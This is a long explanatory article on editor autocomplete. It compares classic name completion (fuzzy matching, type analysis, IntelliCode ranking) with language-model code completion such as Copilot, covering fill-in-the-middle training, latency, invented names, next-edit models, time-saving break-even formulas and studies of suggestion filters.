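# AI autocomplete that writes whole functions: how it differs from name completion, and what it does to programming speed, code quality and reliance

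## How editors complete names that already exist

Code editors widely use two kinds of autocomplete to suggest how to continue the text a programmer is typing. Name completion, which dates from the 1990s, offers names that already exist in the program or in the libraries it uses. Model completion, which spread after 2021, uses a language model to predict new code at the cursor, from a few characters to a whole function. Name completion is the baseline for judging whether model completion changes programmers' speed, code quality and habits, because programmers without a language model in their editor usually still have name completion.

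A code editor is a program for writing programs. The fuller versions, integrated development environments, also run the code and help find its faults. Much of what a programmer types consists of identifiers: the names of variables (stored values), functions (pieces of code that each do a job), types (kinds of data, such as text or whole numbers) and fields (single items inside a larger piece of data). Here is a small function in TypeScript, a language common on the web:

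```
function getUserName(user: User): string {
  return user.firstName + " " + user.lastName;
}
```

The first line holds the signature, which is the function's name, inputs and output type. This function takes a user and returns text, a type written as `string`. The body is the code between the braces that does the work. Other parts of the program can use the function by writing its name. Other programs can too, if the author publishes it in a library, a collection of ready-made code. The names in a library that other programs can use make up its API.

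Teams keep their code in a shared repository, often on the website GitHub. A programmer saves a set of changes there as a commit, then typically opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version. A release is a version that the team publishes for its users.

### From typed letters to a ranked list

To complete a name, the editor first parses the file into a syntax tree, a structure that records which pieces of code sit inside which others. It uses the tree to build a table of the names in scope, meaning the names that code at the cursor may use, along with their types. Scope matters because programmers reuse names. The Renegade Coder's *Not All Code Completion Is Generative AI* points out that two variables with the same name in separate functions are unrelated, and that the editor uses the tree to tell them apart.

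The editor also uses the cursor's position to choose which names to list. In Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger development environment, typing a period in C# or a double colon in C++ opens a list of valid members, according to Microsoft's *IntelliSense in Visual Studio*. The editor looks up the type of the expression before the period and lists only that type's members. After `user.` in the function above, the list would hold `firstName`, `lastName` and any other members of `User`.

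One example is clangd, an open-source completion tool for C and C++. According to the opening comment of LLVM's *CodeComplete.cpp*, it gets candidates from the compiler's analysis of the open file and from an index of names elsewhere. It merges the two sets, groups functions that share a name, then scores and ranks the results. If the chosen name is declared in a file that the current one doesn't yet include, clangd can add the include line.

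The editor then narrows the list using the letters typed. Prefix matching, the simplest method, keeps only the names that begin with those letters. If a programmer looking for `getUserName` types "gun", the first letters of its three words, prefix matching removes the name because it doesn't begin with "gun". Typing "get" would keep it, along with every other name that starts with "get", and a large program has many.

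Fuzzy matching finds names that contain the typed letters in order, even with other letters between them. *IntelliSense*, the guide to completion in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, gives the example of typing "cra" to find `createApplication`. Without a further rule, far too many names would match. For example, "gun" would match `groupName`, which someone typing those letters is unlikely to want.

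So matching depends on where a letter falls in the name. The rules in LLVM's *FuzzyMatch.h*, modelled on those of Visual Studio Code, treat capitals and underscores as signs that a new word begins inside a name. The first typed letter must match the start of a word, and after a gap, the next match must normally start a word too. Names that pass receive up to 4 points per typed letter: 1 for the match, 1 more if the letter has the same case or starts a word, and 2 more if it directly follows the previous match or begins the name.

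In `getUserName`, the g earns all 4 points. The U and the N each start a word but stand alone, so they earn 2 points each, and the name scores 8 out of 12. In `getUnit`, the n directly follows the U and earns 4 points, so that name scores higher.

| Name | Does it begin with "gun"? | Fuzzy matching, letter by letter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gunzip` | Yes | g 4, u 4, n 4 | 12 of 12 |
| `getUnit` | No | g 4, U 2, n 4 | 10 of 12 |
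| `getUserName` | No | g 4, U 2, N 2 | 8 of 12 |
| `groupName` | No | No match: after a gap, the u falls inside "group" | None |
| `begun` | No | No match: the g falls inside the word | None |

A match can also lose points for skipped letters. It loses 3 for skipping the first letter of a name and 1 for skipping the start of a later word, so typing "name" still finds `getUserName` but scores 10 points out of 16. The weights vary between scorers. pkg.go.dev's *stringscore*, a copy of an older scorer from Visual Studio Code, gives 1 point for a letter, with bonuses of 5 for a consecutive match, 7 for the start of a word and 8 for the start of the string.

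The match score is only one factor in the final order. Visual Studio Code can also move up names that appear near the cursor, so that a variable from the same loop comes before one from elsewhere in the function. If the result of a call will be assigned to a whole-number variable, an editor could sensibly list functions that return whole numbers first. clangd sorts tied candidates alphabetically.

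### What a name on the list guarantees

With good type information, every name on the list exists and is legal at that spot, though the programmer may still pick the wrong one. Code from a language model doesn't come with that guarantee. Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2022) note in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* that Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, could use functions and variables that were undefined or out of scope.

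The guarantee depends on the quality of the type information, though. JavaScript doesn't require programmers to state types, and if a JavaScript library comes without a file that declares them, Visual Studio Code may not suggest its methods and variables. The editor also has a cruder mode that suggests words from the text of open files, whether or not they name anything in the code. It may also be unable to analyze unfinished code, and code is unfinished for most of the time that someone is typing it.

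Even the best analysis checks only that the types agree. If `getUserName` and `getUserEmail` both take a user and return text, both pass, and only the programmer knows which one the program needs.

Name completion also can't supply logic that nobody has written. In the example function, it will finish `firstName` and `lastName` after a letter or two, but it can't suggest joining them with a space.

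Name completion saves programmers from having to remember and type full names. *Do Software Engineers Use Autocompletion Features Differently Than Other Developers?* (Amlekar, Rincón Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) used editor logs covering 15,000 hours of work by 85 developers. The developers used completion for local variables, types, methods, fields, properties and parameters. After removing events of unknown type, the researchers found that developers cancelled completions slightly more often than they accepted them (42,365 times versus 38,627). A cancelled list may still have helped, since a programmer may open it just to check how a name is spelled.

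### Machine learning reorders the list

A completion list can be correct but slow to use. Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues (2019) observe in *Pythia* that scrolling through a long alphabetical list is often slower than typing the full name. Some types in scientific libraries have many members. A programmer who writes `array_inner_product = array1.` almost certainly wants `dot`, the function that computes an inner product, but the alphabetical list opens with `all`, `any` and `argmax`.

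Microsoft's IntelliCode add-on moved the likeliest names to the top of the list of suggestions. According to *Introducing Visual Studio IntelliCode* (2018), the first model learned from more than 2,000 public projects on GitHub, each with over 100 stars, which work like bookmarks. The model worked only for C#.

Microsoft compared several ways to learn how to order suggested names for Pythia, the system it built into IntelliCode for Python. The crudest is to count how often each name occurs in existing code and put the most common first. A Markov chain also uses the calls that came just before. For instance, after a program has checked that a file exists and then removed it, the next file operation is a rename or a move 22% of the time. Pythia is a neural network that reads up to 1,000 tokens (words and symbols) of the code before the cursor.

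The researchers trained and tested these methods on 2,700 Python projects with 15.8 million calls, and checked where the name that the original programmer had used stood on each list:

| Order of the list | Right name first | Right name in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 36% | 47% |
| By frequency | 38% | 64% |
| Markov chain | 58% | 83% |
| Neural network (Pythia) | 71% | 92% |

That is a large improvement in the completion lists, but the test does not show whether it improves programming, because it replayed finished code and no programmers took part.

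A model that ranks names can still guarantee that every name it suggests exists, if it has to choose from the list that the type analysis produced. Svyatkovskiy, Lee and colleagues (2020) built such a system in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion*, and Microsoft adopted it in IntelliCode. The network gives each candidate a score *s*. The candidate's probability is *e* to the power *s*, divided by the sum of the same quantity over every name on the list. Only names on the list get a probability, so the model can't invent one.

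The restriction also improved accuracy. Among networks of similar design and about 50 megabytes in size, a model that drew on its own fixed vocabulary put the right name first 56% of the time, while one that ranked the list from the type analysis did so 69% of the time. This makes sense, because picking from a short list of valid names is easier than recalling one from everything seen in training.

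By contrast, Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *IntelliCode Compose*, trained a language model on 1.2 billion lines of Python, C#, JavaScript and TypeScript to generate code token by token, up to a whole line. Most editors at the time completed only methods, API names or arguments. Compose also produced the punctuation, the keywords and the local variables to pass in, and it inferred types from the surrounding text without type analysis. For Python, its predictions had an average edit similarity of 86.7% to the real code, where 100% means identical. By the definitions above, this is already model completion, one line at a time, because the tool writes code that may never have existed, with no guarantee that every name is real.

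Microsoft deprecated IntelliCode's extensions for Visual Studio Code on November 12, 2025, and now recommends Copilot there, according to Real Python's *Visual Studio IntelliCode*, though IntelliCode still comes with Visual Studio. DevClass' *VS Code update brings agent overload, TypeScript 7 preview* reported that the main extension had more than 60 million users. Visual Studio Code still offers plain name completion without the extensions.

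### From IntelliSense to Copilot

- Mid-1990s: Microsoft ships IntelliSense, which The Renegade Coder identifies as the first tool to demonstrate code completion. Eclipse and IntelliJ, two editors popular for Java, follow by the early 2000s.
- 2012: Researchers build a completion engine for Java from statistics on short runs of tokens. It outperforms the one in Eclipse, as Sarkar and colleagues recount.
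- May 2018: Microsoft announces IntelliCode as an experimental extension. A year later, Microsoft's *Announcing the general availability of IntelliCode plus a sneak peek* (2019) marks its full release for C# and for XAML, a language for describing screen layouts.
- May 2020: Microsoft researchers describe IntelliCode Compose, which finishes whole lines.
- June 29, 2021: GitHub, by then a Microsoft company, opens a technical preview of Copilot to a small group of testers. On launch day Visual Studio Magazine (2021) compares its suggestions to those of IntelliSense and IntelliCode, but adds that Codex takes it beyond both.
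- June 21, 2022: GitHub (2022) releases Copilot to all individual developers for $10 a month or $100 a year, and free of charge to verified students and the maintainers of popular open-source projects.

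## How a language model writes a function body from its signature

In model completion, a language model treats a program as text and predicts how it continues. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, to continue ordinary writing, but it could also write code. Tabnine put it into a completion tool that year. *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) surveys 90 systems, and Tabnine's is the earliest of its kind among them. Copilot followed in 2021, using Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained specifically on code.

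Suppose a programmer types this comment and signature in a TypeScript file, and then stops:

```
// Returns the median of a list of numbers.
function median(values: number[]): number {
```

The type `number[]` means a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even number of items. Name completion can suggest only individual names here, such as `values`, but model completion can suggest the whole body.

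### From a keystroke to a prompt

Programmers type several letters a second. If the editor sent a request to the model after every letter, most answers would come back too late to be useful, so editors typically wait for a short pause in typing.

Even then, the editor may not need a new request. According to *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), a post by the Visual Studio Code team, if the new letters match a suggestion on the screen, the editor keeps showing the rest of it. Otherwise it looks for a stored suggestion that still fits, and then for an unfinished request from the previous keystroke whose answer it can use. If all of that fails, it builds a new prompt, the text that goes to the model. Some tools add a small classifier that decides whether a request is worth making.

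The prompt is the model's only information about this program. It can't hold everything, because a large program runs to millions of lines and a longer prompt takes longer to process. Visual Studio Code gathers material from the current file, other open files and the rest of the project. The code before the cursor includes the imports, the lines at the top of a file that name the libraries it uses. The code after the cursor may already call `median`. An open test file may list the results the function should return.

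Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the prompt for the newest Copilot model. It contains snippets of recently viewed code, the current file with line numbers, the programmer's recent edits, and a three-line block with the cursor's position and the text there. Putting the cursor block last saves time because the server can reuse its calculations for the start of a prompt as long as that start stays the same. The cursor moves at nearly every keystroke, so a marker inside the file's text would force the server to redo its calculations for all the text after the marker.

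### Filling the gap at the cursor

A language model writes from left to right, but the cursor is usually in the middle of a file. A model that received only the code before the cursor might duplicate a closing brace or a function that appears later in the file.

Fill-in-the-middle training solves this by rearranging the training text. The trainers take a finished file and cut it at two random points, which gives a prefix, a middle and a suffix. They then move the middle to the end and put special markers at the joins:

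| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in the file | Prefix: the comment and signature | Middle: the body | Suffix: the rest of the file |
| Order in training | Prefix | Suffix | Middle |

The model still learns to predict each token from the ones before it, but by the time it reaches the middle, those include the code on both sides of the gap. The network itself needs no change. When a programmer uses the tool, the editor sends the model the code before the cursor, the code after it and the marker that opens the middle, and the model then generates the missing code.

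GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that general-purpose chat models did this badly. They inserted code in the wrong place, repeated the code before the cursor and overwrote the code after it. GitHub therefore trained a specialized model, starting with code from nearly 10 million repositories in more than 600 programming languages. Besides next-token prediction, the training included filling gaps and matching functions to their docstrings, which are comments that describe what a function does. This last task is very close to the `median` example.

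### One token at a time

For each position in the new code, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. IntelliCode applied the same formula, but only to a list of valid names. The model's vocabulary, about 200,000 tokens for the newest Copilot model, includes fragments that can spell any name, whether or not that name exists.

Each new token then joins the input for the next one. If the body consists of tokens *t₁*, *t₂* and so on up to *tₙ*, its probability is

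*P*(body | prompt) = *p*(*t₁* | prompt) × *p*(*t₂* | prompt, *t₁*) × … × *p*(*tₙ* | prompt, *t₁*, …, *tₙ₋₁*)

where the bar means "given". A tool typically takes the likeliest token at each step, or one near the top, and doesn't go back to revise it. An early choice therefore constrains everything after it.

The tool also needs a way to end the completion. A model with fill-in-the-middle training can produce a marker that ends the middle. The tool can also cut the text at the end of the line, or use the structure of the code and end the body of `median` at the brace that matches the one at the end of the signature. Visual Studio Code suggests one line or several depending on the context and its confidence in the suggestion, and it adjusts the indentation to fit the file. During training, an early version of GitHub's model learned to write long completions with too many comments because these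 scored well, and GitHub had to add a penalty for needless commentary.

The result appears as ghost text, which isn't part of the file until the programmer accepts it. *Understanding User Mental Models in AI-Driven Code Completion Tools* (Desolda, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tools and found that 11 show grey text inside the code, most of them without waiting for a request. The programmer can usually accept all of it by pressing Tab, accept just the next word or line, or ignore it and keep typing.

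JetBrains, which makes IntelliJ, showed users only 31% of the completions its models generated, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the model has to be fairly small

All this has to happen in a fraction of a second, before the programmer types more. For example, a system at the Chinese company Ant Group delivers its suggestions in under 250 milliseconds, according to *NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025).

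This limits the size of the model, because a chip has to read all the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory to produce each token. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3 terabytes a second needs about 5 milliseconds to read them once, so forty tokens, which is a few lines of code, take about 0.2 seconds. A model ten times as large would need almost 2 seconds on the same hardware, not counting the time to process the prompt and send the answer over the network.

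Engineers can loosen the limit by spreading a large model over several chips, or by having a small model draft several tokens that the large one then checks in a single pass. But they still have to trade speed against accuracy. When GitHub tried existing models for suggesting edits, the small ones were fast but gave poor suggestions, and the large ones were accurate but too slow, so it trained its own. JetBrains lets programmers choose between a small model that runs offline on their own computer and handles a single language, and a larger one in the cloud that handles a group of similar languages.

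A completion tool has to respond between two keystrokes, so it usually runs a weaker model than the best its maker could offer. A coding agent that works for ten minutes can use a much larger model.

### A right answer and a wrong one

Here is a correct body for `median`:

```
  if (values.length === 0) {
    throw new Error("median of an empty list");
  }
  const sorted = [...values].sort((a, b) => a - b);
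  const mid = Math.floor(sorted.length / 2);
  if (sorted.length % 2 === 0) {
    return (sorted[mid - 1] + sorted[mid]) / 2;
  }
  return sorted[mid];
}
```

The function stops with an error if the list is empty. Otherwise it sorts a copy of the list from smallest to largest and finds the middle position, counting from zero. It returns the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even number of items, and the middle value if the number is odd.

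And here is a plausible wrong body:

```
  const sorted = [...values].sort((a, b) => a - b);
  const mid = Math.floor(sorted.length / 2);
  return sorted[mid];
}
```

This is the same code without the two `if` blocks. For the list 1, 2, 3, it correctly returns 2. For 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. For an empty list, it returns `undefined`, JavaScript's missing value, although the signature specifies a number. TypeScript accepts both versions under its standard settings because the types match.

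The two versions can diverge at a single token. Suppose that after the line that defines `mid`, the model gives `return` a probability of 0.5 and `if` 0.4. A tool that always picks the most likely token writes `return`, so the function omits the even case. The programmer can't see from the ghost text that `if` was nearly as likely.

The context contained evidence for averaging the two middle values. The word "median" appears in both the comment and the name, and a good deal of published code under that name handles even-length lists. An open test file with a line that expects 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 would be stronger evidence.

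Some evidence also favored the short version. Some programs take medians only of odd-length lists, such as the nine pixels in a small square of an image, and can safely return the middle element. If the same file contains a `percentile` function that sorts a list and returns a single element, the model may well copy that structure.

The context contains no evidence about empty lists. One programmer would want an error, another a special value that means "not a number", and a third might know that the list is never empty. Even a perfect predictor of code would have to guess which programmer was typing.

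### Invented names and calls

The model could also have written a much shorter body, `return Math.median(values);`, but JavaScript has no `Math.median` function. The call looks right because `Math` has `Math.max` and `Math.min`, and Python's `statistics` library has a `median` function.

Unlike a name completion tool, a language model has no table of real names, so it can misspell even a name that appears in the prompt. GitHub reports that in its own tests, the model wrote `dataet` for `dataset`.

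Missing context has a similar effect. If a program fetches email addresses with `fetchUserEmail`, and the file that defines this function isn't in the prompt, the model may guess `getUserEmail`, which is the more common pattern. A model can also call a function that a library has removed since the model was trained. GitHub trains on recent code partly to keep up with new versions of libraries.

Invented names are often easy to catch, though. In a language with declared types, the editor's ordinary analysis will underline `Math.median` as soon as the programmer accepts it. Some tools, such as JetBrains's, filter out suggestions that don't compile before the programmer sees them. In Python, a bad call may go unnoticed until the program runs that line. The missing even case in `median` is harder to catch, because no compiler will report it.

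### Names and comments as instructions

The programmer could have prevented the wrong `median` with a second comment:

```
// Averages the two middle values if the count is even.
// Throws an error if the list is empty.
```

The comment and the name `median` are the most informative part of the prompt for a completion model, because in its training data the words above a function usually describe the code below. A compiler ignores comments, and renaming the function `f` throughout the program would not change how it runs. In an article on how its engineers write prompts, GitHub (2023) describes the task as creating a "pseudo-document" that leads the model to a useful completion. A programmer who writes a good comment before the body does much the same by hand.

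Comments are unreliable instructions because their wording, not just their meaning, can affect the code a model writes. Mastropaolo and colleagues (2023) gave Copilot differently worded descriptions with the same meaning and got different code in about 46% of cases, as Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell recount in *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*. The different code isn't necessarily worse, since there are many correct ways to write a function such as a median.

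The tool also influences the names programmers choose. Lee and colleagues asked 12 computer science students to define Java interfaces, which are named lists of the functions a piece of code must provide. Each student did one task with Copilot's completions on, one with suggestions they could see but had to type out themselves, and one with Copilot off. The researchers switched off the editor's name completion throughout, so the study tested only model completion.

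The researchers used entropy to measure how predictable the names were. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the names chosen, where *p* is the share of people who chose each name. Four students named each concept in each condition, so the entropy ranges from 0 bits, when all four choose the same name, to 2 bits, when all four differ. In the paper's worked example, an interface for reading and writing data, everyone who saw Copilot's suggestions chose `DataSource`, while those without Copilot chose `Datum`, `GetAndSet`, `Manipulator` and `QueryData`.

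On average, entropy was 1.04 bits higher with Copilot off than with it on, which corresponds to about twice as many equally likely names. With Copilot off, it was also 0.90 bits higher than when students could only look at the suggestions. So most of the effect came from seeing a name, not from the convenience of accepting it with Tab. Three students said they could have improved on a suggested name but that it wasn't worth the effort.

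Twelve students at one university are a small sample, and predictable names aren't always bad. `DataSource` is arguably better than `Datum`. But a predictable name can leave out useful information. For a game character that moves one square at a time, most students with Copilot chose `Movable`, which omits the one-square rule, while one without it chose `TakesSingleStep`. The researchers didn't test what code Copilot would write under each name. Given how completion works, though, a name that leaves out the rule gives the model one less cue to write code that follows it.

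### Suggesting the next edit

Completion only adds text at the cursor, but much of programming is changing existing code, and one change often requires another. In February 2025 GitHub released next-edit suggestions, which propose these further changes. In an example from VS Code's documentation, a programmer renames a class from `Point` to `Point3D`. Copilot suggests adding a `z` variable to the class and, once the programmer accepts, adding `z` to the distance calculation.

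Training such a model requires a record of how people edit. GitHub first tried pull requests, since they consist of changes, but the resulting model rarely edited unfinished code and often did nothing. Pull requests show finished work without the order of the edits, and they contain almost no examples of when to leave code alone. GitHub then recorded editing sessions by volunteers inside the company, and the first model it trained on them outperformed the general-purpose ones.

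That model rewrote a small window around the cursor, from two lines above to five below. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a separate model for changes further away. It predicts only where the next edit belongs, and the existing model then writes the edit. The first version jumped too often because its training data had too few examples of staying put. The team added such examples, including half-typed names, and later rewarded the model for picking the places where programmers went next.

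By then Copilot had three models, and the editor called them in a fixed order, starting with the completion model. A single suggestion could take up to four calls, one after another. The fixed order could also keep a better suggestion from appearing, as VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) shows with a program about feeding penguins. When a programmer types `class Fa`, the completion model suggests `FastingPenguin` because it can only add letters. Replacing `Fa` with `Fish` would be better, but the editor doesn't request a replacement because it already has a completion.

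Microsoft has since merged the three models into one. The new model returns a list of patches, each with a file, a line number, the lines to remove and the lines to add. An empty answer means no suggestion. If the answer contains several patches, the editor shows the first and keeps the rest, so the programmer can press Tab repeatedly without waiting for the model.

According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, training began with 17,454 examples that taught the model the format. The right answer was to make no edit in 45% of them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote eight answers for each case, and a grader gave each answer a reward *R* of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Training then adjusted the probability of each answer in proportion to *R* − *b*, where *b* is a baseline from the eight rewards for that case, so answers that did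 better than the baseline became more likely and the others less likely. The team skipped cases that the model nearly always passed or nearly always failed, because it learns little from them.

The grader combined a large language model with fixed rules. One rule failed any edit that stopped previously working code from compiling. This should make invented names rarer in compiled languages, but the rule applies during training, so a particular suggestion can still contain one.

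Microsoft tested the merger in two steps, using randomized experiments on Copilot users that compared only inline suggestions. Combining nearby and distant edits in one model cut the tokens it wrote per answer by 59%, but suggestions appeared only 7% sooner. One likely reason is that ordinary completion, which makes up over 70% of the opportunities for a suggestion, still ran on its old model. When the second step added completion to the merged model, users dismissed 10% fewer suggestions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Neither experiment measured whether people finished their work faster.

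As of December 2026, paying Copilot users can use the merged model in Visual Studio Code, according to VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026). They can also set how readily suggestions appear (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*, 2026). Inline suggestions are still heavily used despite the spread of coding agents. VS Code recorded more than 61 billion successful model requests over 90 days in the summer of 2026.

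### The two kinds of completion compared

| | Name completion | Model completion |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the suggestion | A table of names from the program and its libraries | Predictions from the prompt, token by token, using patterns in the training code |
| Length | One name, sometimes with the line that imports it | A few characters to a whole function body |
| Guarantees | With good type information, the name exists and is legal at that spot | None in general, though some tools discard code that doesn't compile |
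| Typical error | A real name, but the wrong one: `getUserEmail` for `getUserName` | An invented call such as `Math.median`, or code that runs but fails on some inputs, such as even-length lists |
| What the programmer must check | That this is the name they meant | That every name exists, and that the logic is right, including for cases the comment doesn't mention |

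## When a suggestion saves more time than it costs

Programmers spend time reading suggestions they reject and fixing mistakes they didn't notice at first in the ones they accept. Model completion saves time overall only if the accepted suggestions save more time than this takes.

### The break-even point

Four quantities determine the average gain from a suggestion that a programmer reads:

- *a*: the chance that the programmer uses it
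- *s*: the typing and thinking time it saves if the programmer uses it
- *c*: the expected cost, in time, of correcting it later
- *r*: the time it takes to read

The expected gain is

*a*(*s* − *c*) − *r*

because the programmer always spends *r* but gets *s* − *c* only by using the suggestion. The gain is positive when *a*(*s* − *c*) is larger than *r*. Dividing both sides by *a* gives the break-even condition:

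*s* − *c* > *r*/*a*

The right-hand side is the time spent reading suggestions for each one used. If a programmer uses one suggestion in four, the time it saves has to make up for the time spent reading all four.

In *An Eye for AI* (2026), Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz tracked the eyes of 35 developers. The developers read a suggestion for about 0.9 seconds on average and used at most a quarter of those they read. Reading time divided by the share used (*r*/*a*) is therefore at least 0.9/0.25, so each used suggestion must save at least about 3.6 seconds, after subtracting the time spent correcting it, to make up for the reading. At four characters a second, a programmer types about 14 characters in that time, which is shorter than most lines of code.

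This calculation leaves out the time a programmer needs to regain their train of thought after a suggestion. If that adds *k* seconds per suggestion, the threshold rises to (*r* + *k*)/*a*. With *k* at two seconds, a used suggestion would have to save 11.6 seconds instead of 3.6.

*k* is hard to estimate. Parnin and Rugaber analyzed 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* and found that programmers started coding within a minute in only 10% of them. But a new session usually follows a real break, and a one-second glance at grey text presumably takes much less time to recover from.

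The formula also leaves out some benefits. A programmer may reject a suggestion and still learn from it that a useful function exists. The formula includes only the time spent writing and correcting code, though a team can lose some of the saving before releasing the software.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a more formal version of the same rule. Let *W* be the time to write the code without the suggestion, *E* the time to edit the suggestion after accepting it, *V* the time to check it and *τ* the time spent waiting for it. Without the suggestion the code takes *W*. With it, the expected time is

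*V* + *τ* + *aE* + (1 − *a*)*W*

Subtracting this from *W* leaves *a*(*W* − *E*) − (*V* + *τ*). This is the formula above, with *W* − *E* as the net saving and the wait added to the reading time. An editor should therefore show a suggestion only if

*a* > (*V* + *τ*)/(*W* − *E*)

The derivation assumes that accepting and editing a suggestion is faster than rejecting it and writing the code, and that a rejected suggestion gives no help. Waiting time counts only if the programmer stops to wait.

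### A name, a line and a function body

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the sum changes with length:

| | One name | One line | Ten-line body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of use, *a* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Time saved, *s* | 1.5 s | 8 s | 90 s |
| Later corrections, *c* | 0.1 s | 1 s | 30 s |
| Reading time, *r* | 0.3 s | 1.2 s | 10 s |
| Net saving, *s* − *c* | 1.4 s | 7 s | 60 s |
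| Break-even, *r*/*a* | 0.6 s | 4 s | 50 s |
| Expected gain, *a*(*s* − *c*) − *r* | +0.4 s | +0.9 s | +2 s |

The ten-line body's expected gain is the largest but also the least certain. Its average of 30 seconds for corrections could come from one used body in 20 containing a fault that takes ten minutes to find and fix. If the fault rate is one in ten, *c* doubles to 60 seconds and the expected gain becomes a loss of 4 seconds. The break-even rate is one in 15. A programmer would struggle to tell one in 20 from one in ten in daily work.

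Longer suggestions save more typing, and they may also save the programmer from working out an algorithm. But the programmer has more to check, and a longer suggestion is more likely to contain a mistake. If each line has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-line suggestion is entirely right only about 60% of the time.

The programmer can save reading time by skimming, but this tends to increase the time spent on corrections. Someone who skims the short version of `median` will see a sort and a middle element, and may well accept it without noticing that it fails on even-length lists. Accepting a suggestion also saves thinking time, but a programmer who hasn't worked out the algorithm is less able to check it.

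Whether long suggestions save time depends on how often programmers accept faulty code and how much time they later lose to it, and both have to be measured.

### Hiding suggestions that programmers won't use

An editor could raise the average gain by hiding suggestions that fall below break-even. Ideally, it would estimate all four quantities for each suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict reading time from the prompt and the suggestion, but their best model explained only 13% of the variation, and they expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. Their filter therefore predicts only *a*, the chance of acceptance, and hides suggestions when that chance is too low.

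The filter has two stages. When the programmer pauses, a first model processes the code and the recent session. If its confidence is high enough, it decides before the language model writes a suggestion whether to show one, which saves computing as well as reading. Otherwise, the language model writes the suggestion and a second model decides whether to show it. The second model's most useful inputs were Copilot's confidence in the suggestion and the suggestion's length.

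The researchers trained and tested the filter on two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions in about 1,675 hours of coding. The logs came from the August 2022 version, which only offered completion. The second model scored an accepted suggestion higher than a rejected one 78% of the time, and 63% of the time when it had no information about the suggestion itself.

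On the test data, programmers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. The researchers report two settings:

| | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions hidden | 25.3% | 52.9% |
| Share of these that programmers had rejected | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| Suggestions never generated | 12.9% | None |
| Accepted suggestions lost (calculated from the rows above) | About 6% | About 20% |

The last row shows the downside of the aggressive setting. Mozannar and colleagues estimate that this setting would have raised the acceptance rate to 45.6%, but they expect that estimate is too high. Their figures for the hidden suggestions imply a rate of about 38%.

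Hiding suggestions saves time only if reading them would take longer than the accepted ones would save. Under the cautious setting, programmers would have accepted 5.3% of the hidden suggestions. Each suggestion takes 0.9 seconds to read, so the accepted ones would have had to save an average of 17 seconds each to make up for the time spent reading the whole group. Few single lines save that much, but a function body might.

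The test replayed old logs, so no programmer worked with the filter. Filters of this kind also lack information about what the programmer is doing at the time. In *Reading between the lines* (2024), by the same researchers, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. With those labels, a model correctly predicted whether programmers would accept a suggestion 84% of the time, compared with 62% without them.

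Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, tried to infer the programmer's state from behavior. Their filter runs before the language model and does not read any code. It uses typing speed, pauses, movement between files, editor commands and error counts to predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion, and it blocks the request if the predicted chance is 10% or less. The programmer's recent acceptance rate was the strongest predictor. Fast, unbroken typing and frequent use of the editor's automatic fixes were associated with rejection.

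The team trained the filter on 2,318 suggestions and then ran it in a Visual Studio Code plugin at their research center. Before they added the filter, programmers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. The filter then blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and programmers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422, or 34.2%.

The filter's removal of bad suggestions can't explain all of that rise. Even if programmers would have rejected every blocked suggestion, the acceptance rate would have risen from 18.4% to only about 28%. Accepted suggestions also rose from 18% to 22% of all requests, which blocking requests alone can't cause. Programmers may have paid more attention once there were fewer suggestions, but they may also have got used to the tool or moved on to different tasks. The study compared two periods without random assignment, and only nine people used the plugin regularly.

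JetBrains ran randomized tests of a similar design on completion alone. de Moor and colleagues describe two classifiers, each built from many small decision trees. The trigger determines whether to request a completion, using 120 measurements such as typing speed. The filter uses several hundred more, including features of the finished completion, and works alongside fixed rules such as the rule against code that doesn't compile.

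| Change relative to the group without it | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the test | 278 | 205 | 157 | 3,511 |
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Explicit cancellations per completion shown | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| Share of code that completion wrote | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |

\* Not statistically significant.

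The filter made programmers much more likely to accept the suggestions they saw, but completion may also have written less of their code. Both can happen because the filter also hides some suggestions that programmers would have accepted. Suppose programmers accept 30 of 100 suggestions, and a filter hides 40, including 4 that they would have accepted. They now accept 26 of 60, so the acceptance rate rises by 44% while the number of accepted suggestions falls by 13%. JetBrains's tests had so few users that the fall in completion's share of the code could be due to chance, though it occurred in all three languages.

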